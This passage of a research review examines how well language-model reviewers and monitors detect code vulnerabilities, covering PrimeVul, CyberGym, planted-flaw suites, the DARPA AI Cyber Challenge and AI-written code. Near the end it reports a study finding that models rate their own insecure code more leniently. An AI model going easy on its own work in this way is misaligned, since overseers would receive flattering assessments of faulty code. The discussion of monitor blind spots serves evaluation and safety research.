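PrimeVul also includes a stricter test, which pairs each vulnerable function with its corrected version. The model classifies the two separately and gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the corrected one. GPT-4 did this for 13% of the pairs, compared with 23% for random guessing.

Later models have hardly improved. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested several on 200 PrimeVul pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% right, GPT-5.2 got 8% and Grok 4.3 got 18%. Flipping a coin for each function would get 25% right, but it would also reverse the answers in another 25%. The models rarely reverse them, so they aren't really worse than a coin. On a set of 1,000 pairs, Opus 4.8 got 17.7% right and reversed only 1.9%. It failed mainly because it usually gave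 both versions the same answer. GPT-5.2 flagged both functions in 82% of these pairs.

This weakness doesn't show in scores on single functions. *TREAT* (2025) reports an F1 of 73.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 on single PrimeVul functions. But Cichoń and Dmitruk point out that a model that flags every function gets an F1 of 67% when half the functions are vulnerable. In their experiments, F1 mostly reflected how often a model raised a warning and was a poor measure of whether it could tell flawed code from the fixed version.

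PrimeVul's functions come from public projects, and most have CVE records that these models could have seen in training. The low scores on pairs are therefore evidence that exposure alone doesn't make a model good at reviewing code, but they don't rule out memory. A model that remembers that a function was vulnerable, but not how the maintainers fixed it, would flag both versions. Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't test this explanation, and a model might instead flag both because the function does something that looks risky. Either way, such a monitor would have a high detection rate on historical flaws but constantly raise false alarms on the corrected code.

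The pairs may be partly unfair, because a single function doesn't always show whether its inputs have already passed a safety check. But the models seem to use less information than they have. When Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of open models, it ranked the vulnerable version above the corrected one in 78% of pairs of similar length. Ranking two versions is easier than judging each separately, but the models' own answers were at or near chance even on ranking.

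### CyberGym before and after the cutoff

CyberGym contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects written mainly in C and C++. In its main task, an agent receives the unfixed code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes that code but not the fixed version. The result can be checked automatically, which avoids disputes over whether a warning was right.

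The description typically has about 24 words and usually gives the flaw's type, cause and approximate location, which a monitor isn't told. Without the description, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 9.4% to 3.5%.

Wang and colleagues compared flaws disclosed before and after each model's cutoff. The intervals in the last column, calculated from their counts, show the range of differences compatible with the data. A negative fall means the model did better on the newer flaws.

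| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Newer flaws | 95% interval for the fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% | 88 | −9 to 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% | 142 | −1 to 7 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% | 8.0% | 113 | −7 to 4 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% | 2.8% | 142 | −5 to 2 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. This is some evidence that memory of the flaw doesn't matter much in this task. But the intervals are so wide compared with the scores that even GPT-4.1's drop of about two-fifths in success rate could be due to chance.

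Without the description, GPT-4.1 reproduced 5 of the 142 newer flaws, or 3.5%, the same rate as on the whole benchmark. The matching rates in this setting, which is closer to a monitor's work, give no sign that the model relied on memory, but five successes are too few to be sure.

Models have become much better since then. The best result Wang and colleagues report is 22.0%, for GPT-5 with more reasoning on a sample of 300 tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 83.1% on all 1,507 tasks, according to Tech Jack Solutions. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a survey from August, lists 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

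These scores weaken one argument against memorization. Wang and colleagues took the low success rates as a sign that models weren't just retrieving answers, but this no longer applies to models that solve more than 80% of the tasks. Their other argument still holds. The reasoning needed to build a working input is mostly not public, so a model that remembers a flaw usually still has to work out how to build that input.

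### When agents must find the flaw themselves

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) removed the description and tests agents on 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. An agent gets only the code and the tools to build and run it. The agent must find a flaw, prove it with a crash and repair it without breaking the project's tests. In an easier version, the agent receives the crashing input and the crash report and only has to repair the flaw.

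| Model | Repairs a flaw it is shown | Finds and repairs any flaw | Finds and repairs the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

These agents easily repair a flaw once somebody has found it, so a high repair score is a poor guide to how many flaws they would detect.

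The last column is the closest to a detection rate, because it shows how often the agent dealt with a specific known flaw. It probably understates the agents' ability, since an agent that found and repaired a different flaw first had no reason to keep looking. But a monitor can't stop at the first problem, because the change it is reviewing may contain a second, more serious one.

About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's successes involved a flaw other than the intended one. If the agents had mainly been recalling the record of the intended flaw, we'd expect them to have found it more often. But an old version of a large project contains many flaws that people have since reported and fixed, so the agents may have remembered some of those.

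Shi and colleagues also split their results by date. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.4% of the older flaws and 18.8% of the newer ones. Without a cost limit, it succeeded on 34.2% and 34.8%. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 21.7% on the older flaws to 13.0% on the newer ones, but the difference was again not statistically significant.

The two benchmarks provide seven comparisons by date. In five, the scores differ by less than one percentage point. In the other two, which involve GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, the success rate falls by about 40%. Chance could explain both drops, but the results don't rule out an effect of memory.

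### A much larger gap in OpenAI's test

*GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's own comparison of how well models turn older and newer known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI made the comparison because of concerns that exposure to historical flaws had affected benchmark results. The GPT-6 Astra model scored 100% on the existing ExploitBench but 39.0% on a new version with flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% in runs that a limit on the number of turns cut short less often.

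These drops are far larger than those in the CyberGym studies, but memory is only one possible cause. The new version has only 20 flaws, all in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and OpenAI says some of them may be impossible to exploit in the required way. The test also measures attack skills, which a monitor doesn't need in order to notice a flaw. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a perfect score on older public flaws can be a poor guide to performance on new ones.

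### Flaws that nobody had reported

The strongest evidence against a pure memory account comes from unreported flaws. If no report or fix exists, a model can't have memorized one.

Wang and colleagues confirmed 34 such flaws. Agents found nine by accident while working on CyberGym tasks, when inputs they produced also crashed the latest version of a project. Agents found the other 25 in a deliberate search of 431 open-source projects, where they received only the code. GPT-4.1 found 7 of these 25 and GPT-5 found 22, including 4 that both found.

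Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview are on a much larger scale. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts the company's announcement that the model had found unreported flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the total in the thousands, and describes a more measured reaction among security specialists.

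Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. CVE records increased after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model, but spending on searching for flaws increased too. A weaker model with the same budget might also have found many of these flaws.

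That uncertainty is only about how much better Mythos Preview is than other models. Models can detect flaws without having read about them, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had already done in 2025.

Familiarity with the code may still have helped the models find new flaws. The projects that Wang and colleagues searched are public, and the models had probably seen their documentation, past bugs and earlier versions of their code. A model that knows how a library normally manages memory could use that knowledge to spot an unreported mistake in it. It would have less background knowledge to use when checking a file that an agent had just written.

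A list of discovered flaws also doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the models missed. GPT-5 found 73% of the relevant unreported flaws in the 431 projects if there were 30 of them, but less than 1% if there were 3,000. The same applies to the thousands of flaws that Mythos Preview found.

Searching for flaws is also more forgiving than monitoring. A searcher can spend hours on one project, then try another, and it succeeds if it finds anything serious. A monitor has to judge each change it receives, usually in less time. To measure how many flaws a monitor would miss in unfamiliar code, testers need code the model hasn't seen and a complete list of the flaws in it.

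## Can planted flaws and synthetic codebases stand in for unfamiliar code?

Planted flaws and synthetic codebases are only a partial substitute for unfamiliar code. A recently planted flaw is new to every model, but if testers put it in a famous project, the surrounding code is still familiar. Code written from scratch for a test is less familiar, but it can be much easier or much harder than real code. When researchers generated new projects at three levels of difficulty, one agent succeeded on 44% of its attempts at the easy ones and 13% at the hard ones.

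Testers can make their own flaws in three ways, and each leaves something for a model to recognise.

| Design | What is new to the model | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw planted in a real project | The flaw | The surrounding code, the original version of the altered lines, and similar flaws from the past |
| A small test program written around a flaw | The program, until someone publishes it | The type of flaw, and the whole program once it is public |
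| A whole codebase generated for the test | The project, its layout and its flaws | Public libraries, common coding patterns and well-known types of flaw |

### Knowing where every flaw is

All three designs appeal to testers because the testers know where the flaws are and can calculate a detection rate. They can't calculate one from a count of newly discovered flaws.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) chose small artificial programs for its test suite partly because results on real software are hard to score. Its user guide, *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++* (2012), explains that testing on real software means checking every warning, often without reaching a firm verdict, and searching by hand for flaws that no tool reported. The NSA also considered planting flaws in real software, but thought this would be too complex and cover too few kinds of code.

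In *The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD)*, Black (2025) describes a public collection of more than 450,000 test programs at NIST, the US standards agency. Black wants a test suite to have realistic code, known flaws, and a large number and variety of them. Ordinary software lacks a full list of its flaws, small test programs lack realism, and software with CVE records offers too few cases. Planting flaws in real software is an attempt to meet all three criteria. The criteria don't cover whether the code is new to the reviewer, which hardly mattered when reviewers were conventional scanners.

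NIST never removes or changes a program in the collection, so that researchers can repeat each other's experiments exactly. The drawback is that every new language model has another chance to train on the same programs.

### Juliet's file names give away the answers

The collection includes Juliet, a suite of small programs that NSA first released in December 2010. NIST's *Juliet 1.3 Changes From 1.2* reports 64,099 test cases in C and C++ and 28,886 in Java. Each test case is a page or two long and targets one type of flaw. Most also contain a version of the same code without the flaw, so testers can measure false alarms as well as the detection rate.

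A Juliet file might have a name that starts with `CWE89_SQL_Injection`. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a public list of flaw types, and number 89 is SQL injection, an injection flaw involving database commands. Inside the file, the flawed function is called `bad()` and the sound one `good()`. A model could therefore get every answer right by reading the names, without understanding the code, even if it had never seen Juliet in training.

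Researchers who use Juliet try to remove these clues. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2024) describes deleting the comments, which explain the flaws, and renaming files, classes, functions and variables. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) also replaces telltale words in the messages that the Java programs print.

Changing the names in a program doesn't remove what a model remembers of it, though. In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) consider it likely that models have trained on Juliet, because it is public. The NSA generated most of Juliet's programs from templates, and Black calls them "strikingly similar in structure". A model that has seen thousands of them might recognise a template even with different names.

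Juliet's programs are also short and simple, which NSA warned "may inflate results" because tools may catch flaws in them that they would rarely catch in real programs. Korda and Evron cite earlier research in which detectors were on average 10.5% more accurate on synthetic datasets such as Juliet than on real-world ones. Simplicity, revealing names and memory could all contribute to that difference, and the average doesn't show how much each one contributes.

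*Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) still relies on the suite's simplest cases, which average 38.5 lines.

### The OWASP Benchmark comes with an answer sheet

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a similar suite as a Java web application. According to OWASP, version 1.2 has 2,740 tests, each containing either a real flaw or code that only looks flawed. The file names are neutral, such as `BenchmarkTest00001`, but the tests' web addresses contain short codes for the type of flaw, such as `cmdi` for command injection.

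The type alone doesn't show whether a test is a flaw or a trap, but the full answers are also public, in a spreadsheet that comes with each version. A model that had memorized the spreadsheet for the version being used could pass without reading any code. Remembering one from another version would help less, because test 00001, for example, concerned directory queries in version 1.0 and weak encryption in version 1.1.

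The scoring does prevent one kind of misleading result. OWASP subtracts the false-positive rate from the detection rate:

$$\text{score} = \text{detection rate} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

A tool that finds 98% of the flaws and flags 5% of the traps scores 93, and one that flags everything scores zero, although it would still earn credit under F1. But this score can't distinguish a model that has memorized the answers from one that works them out.

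A high score may not require memory. ZAP, an open-source scanner that probes a running application with fixed rules, passed 224 of the 251 command injection tests (89%). Its developers may have tuned it to the benchmark, but OWASP also describes most of the tests as "considerably simpler than real applications".

Some researchers now use real code alongside these tests. *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) combines the 1,230 cases of the benchmark's Python version with a small set of real projects.

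### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered automated systems that combined language models with conventional tools. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in open-source projects, and the systems found 54 of them (86%) and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws, which would make the detection rate 77%, but later corrected the number to 63.

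The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the competition, puts the number at 25, in ten projects. At the semifinal, a year before the final, the systems found 22 planted flaws and one unplanted flaw, in the database program SQLite (DARPA, 2024).

Because of these unplanned flaws, the testers' list was complete only for the flaws they had planted. Counting every other warning as a false alarm would have penalised the systems for correct warnings.

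The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand and modelled them on past ones, partly to avoid contamination, so a model couldn't have memorised reports of these exact flaws. But the 24 projects included curl, a widely used data transfer tool, and Wireshark, a network traffic analyser, and the models had probably seen both codebases in training. The competition had no unfamiliar projects for comparison, so its results can't show how much familiarity with the code helped the models.

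Zhang and colleagues used fuzzing to test how many of the flaws were easy to find. Fuzzing is a conventional technique that runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs until one makes it fail. It can't benefit from a language model's memory of the code, so it is a useful control.

| Language | Planted flaws | Flaws that fuzzing found | Other flaws that the teams' systems found |
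|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 of 19 |
| Both | 63 | 34 | 22 of 29 |

More than half of the planted flaws required no understanding of the code. The organisers made some easy on purpose, to test how well the systems repaired them. But the systems found 76% of the flaws that fuzzing missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit this mostly to the language models.

Of these 22 harder flaws, 15 were in tasks that resembled reviewing a pull request, where the system knew which lines had changed. This is encouraging for monitors, which have the same advantage. However, the systems could run the code and try thousands of inputs, while a monitor may only read it.

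The 86% also combines the results of all seven systems. A flaw counted as found if any of them found it, so a company that relied on one system should expect a lower rate. On the other hand, several systems crashed or had bugs unrelated to their ability to find flaws. The winning system, for example, was unavailable for all the tasks from one Java project.

### Clues that come from the planting

A planted flaw can stand out because somebody planted it. A few of those in the DARPA final were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", a custom from hacking competitions. The code changes also differed in size. Those with a planted flaw altered between 163 and 1,407 lines, while those without one altered from about 3,200 to more than a million, so a reviewer could in principle have separated the two groups by size alone.

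An earlier US government programme, STONESOUP, had a more basic problem. It produced 7,770 test cases by inserting flawed snippets into 16 real applications, but the snippets were unrelated to what the applications did. NIST researchers concluded that these flaws didn't resemble real programmers' mistakes. They also found that the more automated the planting, the less realistic the flaws tend to be.

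*GraftyVul* (2026) describes a method that should make automatically planted flaws more realistic. A language model takes real flaws that a security company has found and recreates them in open-source projects, with a working demonstration that an attacker could exploit each one. However, the host projects are still public. In the hardware competition with the OpenTitan chip, where models found 75% to 83% of the planted flaws, the public original revealed the flaws.

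### BenchVul and TitanVul

Researchers have also generated individual functions to fill gaps in collections of real flaws. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) introduces two datasets. BenchVul is a test set with 50 flawed and 50 corrected functions for each of 25 dangerous flaw types. TitanVul is a training set of 38,863 flawed functions and their fixes, selected from seven public collections.

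They used these to check whether a detector's score on a dataset's own test split, the part held back from training, carries over to other data. The next table compares the test-split scores of UniXcoder, a small code model, with its scores on BenchVul. Scores are accuracy, the share of functions classified correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Own test split | BenchVul | Change, in points |
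|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 77.6% | 51.9% | −25.7 |
| CVEfixes | 71.3% | 60.7% | −10.6 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 59.5% | 52.3% | −7.2 |
| SafeCoder | 71.3% | 71.6% | +0.3 |
| CleanVul | 66.5% | 69.5% | +3.0 |
| DiverseVul | 58.8% | 61.9% | +3.1 |
| PrimeVul | 54.9% | about 64% | about +9 |
| TitanVul | 58.4% | 76.7% | +18.3 |

The version trained on BigVul looked like the best detector on its own test split, but it was barely better than guessing on BenchVul. Li and colleagues blame the datasets' quality and cite earlier findings that 20% to 71% of the labels in widely used collections are wrong. A model that learns a dataset's wrong labels scores higher by repeating them on that dataset's test split, and duplicated functions inflate the score further.

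But for four of the eight datasets, the score was at least three points higher on BenchVul, the separate test set, than on the dataset's own test split. Li and colleagues attribute TitanVul's rise to better training data. This is plausible, since the version of the model trained on TitanVul scored highest of the eight on BenchVul, but it doesn't explain why that version did so much worse on TitanVul's own split. BenchVul may be easier, because the researchers chose functions whose flaws are visible without any surrounding code. Reviewers also judged 92% of a sample of its pairs to be correct, so wrong labels should lower a good detector's score only slightly.

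Li and colleagues then used language models to generate 100 more flawed functions for each of the 25 types and added them to the training data. UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul rose from 76.7% to 87.4%. For passwords written directly into the code, it rose from 60% to 83%.

That gain probably overstates how much better the detector would be on real code, because the same generator also wrote part of BenchVul. The seven collections contained only 21 examples of hard-coded passwords, so at least 29 of BenchVul's 50 must have been generated. The researchers made sure no function appeared in both sets, but the detector could still have learned the generator's style. Separate scores for the real and the generated functions would have shown whether it did.

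### Whole repositories written for a test

In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated 353 complete repositories in six programming languages. Five AI agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, divided the work. One researched a type of flaw, others designed the application and its tests, another wrote the code and planted the flaws, and the last reviewed the result. An automatic check kept a repository only if its ordinary functions worked and its security tests could detect the flaws.

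The agents received the code and a description of what it should do, but weren't told how many flaws there were or where. They had to repair every flaw without breaking anything. The best of nine models, GLM-5.3, did this in 28.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did it in 26.1%.

A single missed or badly repaired flaw counted as failure, so these figures aren't detection rates. The 353 repositories contain 1,285 flaws, an average of between three and four each. An agent with an independent 70% chance of repairing each flaw would fully repair only 34% of the repositories with three flaws and 24% of those with four. In a review of 253 failed attempts, the most common problem, at 38%, was that the agent had protected some of the affected code and left the rest exposed.

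Luo and colleagues didn't run the same agents on comparable real projects, so we can't tell whether generated repositories are easier or harder than real ones. The agents in CyberGym-E2E found and repaired the intended flaw in 16% to 26% of real projects, which looks similar. But that study used different models, and its agents had to find one specific flaw per project.

The repositories differ from real projects in ways that could raise or lower scores. Half of them have about 1,000 lines of code or fewer, while the smallest project in the DARPA final had 16,000. Their small size should make flaws easier to find. But they also contain several serious flaws in very little code, and the designers spread those flaws across files, which could make them harder to find. Experts gave the repositories 4.1 out of 5 for realism, the lowest of their six ratings.

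Another of the study's experiments gives the clearest evidence that novelty and difficulty are separate. Luo and colleagues generated 30 sets of three repositories, each set with one meant to be easy, one medium and one hard. The type of flaw and the kind of application were the same within each set. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each repository five times and succeeded in 44.0% of its runs on the easy versions, 27.3% on the medium ones and 13.3% on the hard ones. All the repositories were new, so the gap can't be due to the model having seen some of them before.

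Testers could therefore get almost any score on new code by adjusting its difficulty. To predict how well a monitor will do at a company, they would need to match the generated code to the company's own in size, complexity and types of flaw, and then check the match against at least some real private code. Generating the code itself is cheap, at about $0.64 per repository, so testers can replace the repositories before they end up in training data.

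## Is AI-written code unfamiliar to an AI reviewer?

AI-written code is only partly unfamiliar to an AI reviewer. The reviewer can't have memorized a file that an agent wrote this morning, but the file's style and many of its mistakes will resemble code the reviewer has seen. That resemblance doesn't seem to make the flaws easier to find. In OpenAI's codebase, the company's AI reviewer found a larger share of the known problems in human-written changes than in changes written by the reviewer's own underlying model.

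A new project has no bug reports, CVE records or earlier versions for a model to have memorized. The model can still use the general patterns it has learned in how programmers name things, arrange functions and make mistakes. If AI-written code follows those patterns closely, it may be familiar to the model even though it is new. Dozono and colleagues raised a similar possibility about recent public code, some of which AI assistants may have helped to write.

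### How predictable AI-written code is

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 human-written functions from about 34,000 public projects with AI versions of the same functions. Of these, 285,249 are in Python, 221,795 in Java and 280,518 in C. For each language, three AI models wrote their own version of each function from its description and signature (its name and inputs). The study extends *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), which covered only Python and Java.

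To measure predictability, the researchers trained simple statistical models that guess each token from the five before it. One learned from human code and the others each learned from one AI model's code. The researchers then tested each of them on code it hadn't seen, from every author. They report the result as *perplexity*:

$$\text{perplexity}_{X\to Y} = 2^{H_{X\to Y}}$$

H is the average negative log-likelihood, in bits per token, that a model trained on X's code assigns to Y's code. A perplexity of 33 means guessing the next token was about as hard as choosing among 33 equally likely options. The middle column below is calculated from the published H values.

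| Language | Human code, model trained on human code | Human code, models trained on AI code |
|---|---|---|
| Python | about 33 | 88 to 89 |
| Java | about 20 | 45 to 55 |
| C | about 24 | 96 to 143 |

Human code was two to six times as hard to predict for the models trained on AI code. The difference was much smaller for models trained on human code, which could predict AI-written code fairly well. AI-written code seems to stay mostly within the range of what people write, but people also write a good deal of code that these AI models don't.

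Names explain much but not all of the difference. When the researchers replaced names and fixed values with placeholders, human code was the least predictable in all three languages. In Python it averaged about 0.95 bits per token, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the AI models' code.

These results make it unlikely that the style of AI-written code is unfamiliar to a reviewer trained largely on human code. They don't show that the reviewer would find the flaws in that code, because the statistical models only count sequences of tokens, and a function can look ordinary and still be wrong.

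### Shorter functions and different flaws

The AI versions were about half as long as the human ones. Improta and colleagues think this is partly because the AI models left out error handling and unusual cases. The researchers didn't test whether the functions worked, which would have been impractical for so many. The last column of the next table gives the range across the three AI models. The warnings come from a conventional scanner, and many may be false alarms.

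| Language | Average lines: human, AI | Human functions with a security warning | AI functions with a security warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8, 6.6 | 5.6% | 5.7% to 8.0% |
| Java | 14.1, 7.8 | 3.0% | 6.1% to 19.6% |
| C | 26.4, 11.4 | 8.9% | 6.7% to 9.4% |

The kinds of flaw differed too. Human-written Java code drew many warnings about complicated logic, whereas AI-written code had more unused inputs and leftover debugging commands. In Python, code from two of the AI models drew about five and six times as many command injection warnings as human-written code.

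In C, the human-written code had the most warnings of buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. But the AI-written functions were much shorter, and they had between 4.1 and 8.5 of these warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with roughly 3.9 for human code.

A different mix of flaws can change a monitor's detection rate even if familiarity has no effect. Suppose a monitor finds 80% of buffer overflows and 40% of timing errors. On a test set with nine overflows for every timing error, it will find 76% of the flaws. If new AI-written code has three overflows for every two timing errors, the monitor will find only 64%.

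The AI models in this comparison are old, however, and one of those used for Python and Java was GPT-3.5. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks that had caused trouble for the earlier models. Its functions were 99% as long as the human versions in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. The scanners reported 933 ordinary defects in Claude's code and 947 in the human code. The main remaining difference was security, with warnings on 30.2% of Claude's functions and 22.7% of the human ones.

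The researchers didn't measure how predictable Opus 4.8's code was. If newer models write more like people, their code may be less uniform than older models' code, but that wouldn't make it unfamiliar to a reviewer that learned from human code.

Whole code changes are harder to characterise than single functions. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes conflicting findings on whether AI-written pull requests are larger or smaller than human ones. Some of the conflicting studies use the same dataset but select different agents and projects from it.

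AI models also repeat old mistakes. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on completing code at places where programmers had once introduced bugs. About 44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to the historical ones. A reviewer that remembers the bug reports could catch these copies more easily, but one that learned the faulty version as normal could miss them. The models were completing existing code that they may have seen in training, though. In a new project they would have no original to reproduce, so the share of exact copies would probably be lower.

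### AI reviewers' results on AI-written code

Several studies measure how well models judge AI-written code, but few include a fair comparison with human code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge 2,686 Java and Python functions, 2,312 of them written by those same models. Each model saw the description and the function, and the researchers ran tests to check its verdict.

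GPT-4-turbo was the best of the eight models. In Java it caught 50% of the faulty functions and wrongly rejected 28% of the sound ones. In Python it caught 65% but wrongly rejected 54% of the sound ones, so its Python verdicts were weak evidence of whether the code worked. These results can't be used to tell whether AI-written faults are harder to find than human ones, because the researchers kept only human functions that passed the tests, which left no faulty ones to find.

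*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) has a similar limitation. GPT-4o correctly judged 68.5% of 492 AI-written pieces of code, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%. The results were different on 164 reference solutions from the same benchmark, but these are supposed to be correct, so they mainly test whether a reviewer accepts correct code.

One encouraging study suggests that models are getting better at finding and repairing vulnerabilities in AI-written code. *Secure Coding with AI* (Sami, 2025) identified 56 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and C# code that GPT models had written for real developers. Models detected and repaired roughly half of them in October 2024 and 75% to 80% in September 2025. With so few vulnerabilities, either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points. The later models may also have seen the code in training, since it comes from an existing research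 dataset.

*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) says there is "every reason to expect" that models' growing ability to find flaws in human code will extend to AI-written code. This is plausible, but it is a prediction rather than a measured result.

A newer dataset could help test whether AI-written code is unfamiliar to an AI reviewer. Farhad and Dass (2026), in *LLMVul*, collected 21,430 C and C++ functions from code changes that carried signs of AI authorship, such as a co-author tag added by the coding tool. Claude Code accounts for about two-thirds of the functions. Farhad and Dass list as an open question whether detectors trained on human code also work on these functions.

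The dataset labels a function as vulnerable if at least two of three pattern-based tools flag it, so a reviewer tested on it would partly be scored on whether it agrees with those tools. One project also supplies 29% of the functions. Each function has a date, so testers can select those dated after a model's knowledge cutoff.

### OpenAI's reviewer on human and AI changes

The most direct comparison comes from OpenAI, where an AI reviewer reads every pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. The author changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests.

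These percentages are closer to precision than to a detection rate, because they don't account for flaws the reviewer missed. They also measure precision imperfectly, since an author may ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor, or accept a wrong one because the change is harmless. People may also respond differently to comments on an agent's code than to comments on their own.

A second experiment comes closer to measuring detection. It used problems in OpenAI's codebase that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. GPT-5.1-Codex reviewed the same code with different limits on its reasoning. At every limit, it found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex-written code. That share also fell faster for Codex-written code as the limits tightened.

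Both sets of changes came from one company's codebase, so the surrounding code was probably about equally familiar to the reviewer. If a familiar style made flaws easier to find, Codex should have done better on its own code. It did worse, which is evidence against AI reviewers having an advantage with AI-written code.

The gap has several possible explanations. Codex may overlook the same problems when reviewing that it overlooked when writing, because the same underlying model does both. The agent may instead have fixed its obvious mistakes before submitting the code, leaving harder ones. The known problems in the two sets may also have differed in difficulty by chance. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of checking may have shifted, but they consider the reviewer similarly effective overall on both kinds of code.

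AI-written code may take more work for people to review, too. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed AI-written code. But conversation length measures effort rather than missed flaws, and much of the extra length came from AI agents joining the discussion.

OpenAI's figures also depend on a deliberate choice to favour precision. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make comments with a high expected value:

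$$\text{value} = P \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - (1-P) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

P is the probability that the comment is correct, and the other terms are the loss it prevents if it is correct, the time needed to check it and the harm from a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking takes five minutes and a false alarm is as harmful as losing ten minutes. The comment is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If a correct comment would save 100 hours instead, a 0.25% chance is enough. A safety monitor that looks for rare but very harmful flaws should therefore report many suspected flaws that an everyday reviewer would not report.

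### Inserted bugs and natural ones

In earlier OpenAI research, a 2024 model called CriticGPT criticised code written by ChatGPT. That work used bugs that people had inserted into the code and bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own. According to Trębacz and colleagues, CriticGPT influenced their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't practical for everyday use.

Testers know where inserted bugs are, but these bugs may be mistakes that no model would make. Natural bugs, which models introduce by accident when they write code, are the kind that a monitor will encounter in real use.

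The known problems in OpenAI's 2025 experiment occurred naturally, but an AI reviewer had already found each of them, so the set leaves out any problems that reviewer missed. The new reviewer therefore probably detects a smaller share of all natural flaws than of the flaws in this set, in both human-written and AI-written code.

### Whether models go easy on their own code

Models sometimes judge their own code too leniently, but this depends heavily on how the code is presented to them. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on coding and computer-use tasks. The models rated the same code as more correct and less risky when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier answer than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one experiment, this made them five times as likely to approve an insecure change.

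To measure the effect on correctness ratings, Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC, a measure of how well ratings separate good code from bad:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{rating of a correct change} > \text{rating of a faulty change})$$

The score is the share of pairs of one correct and one faulty change that a reviewer puts in the right order, with ties counting as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1 and a guessing one 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its own changes in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated them in a later turn of the original conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single answer. It would therefore put about one pair in 100 in the wrong order when rating in a new conversation, and about 11 when writing and rating in a single answer. The ratings of faulty code rose most.

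Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The leniency also mostly disappeared when another model had written the code. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's changes even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own.

A monitor normally reads code in a separate conversation, so it should avoid most of this bias even if it is the same model as the writer. But tests that use a fixed collection of other people's code won't reveal the problem in a system where an agent reviews its own work as it goes.

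The score of 0.99 may also be too high because the tasks came from SWE-bench, and GPT-5 may have memorized some of the reference fixes. It might therefore be worse at telling good changes from bad ones in a new project, even in a separate conversation.

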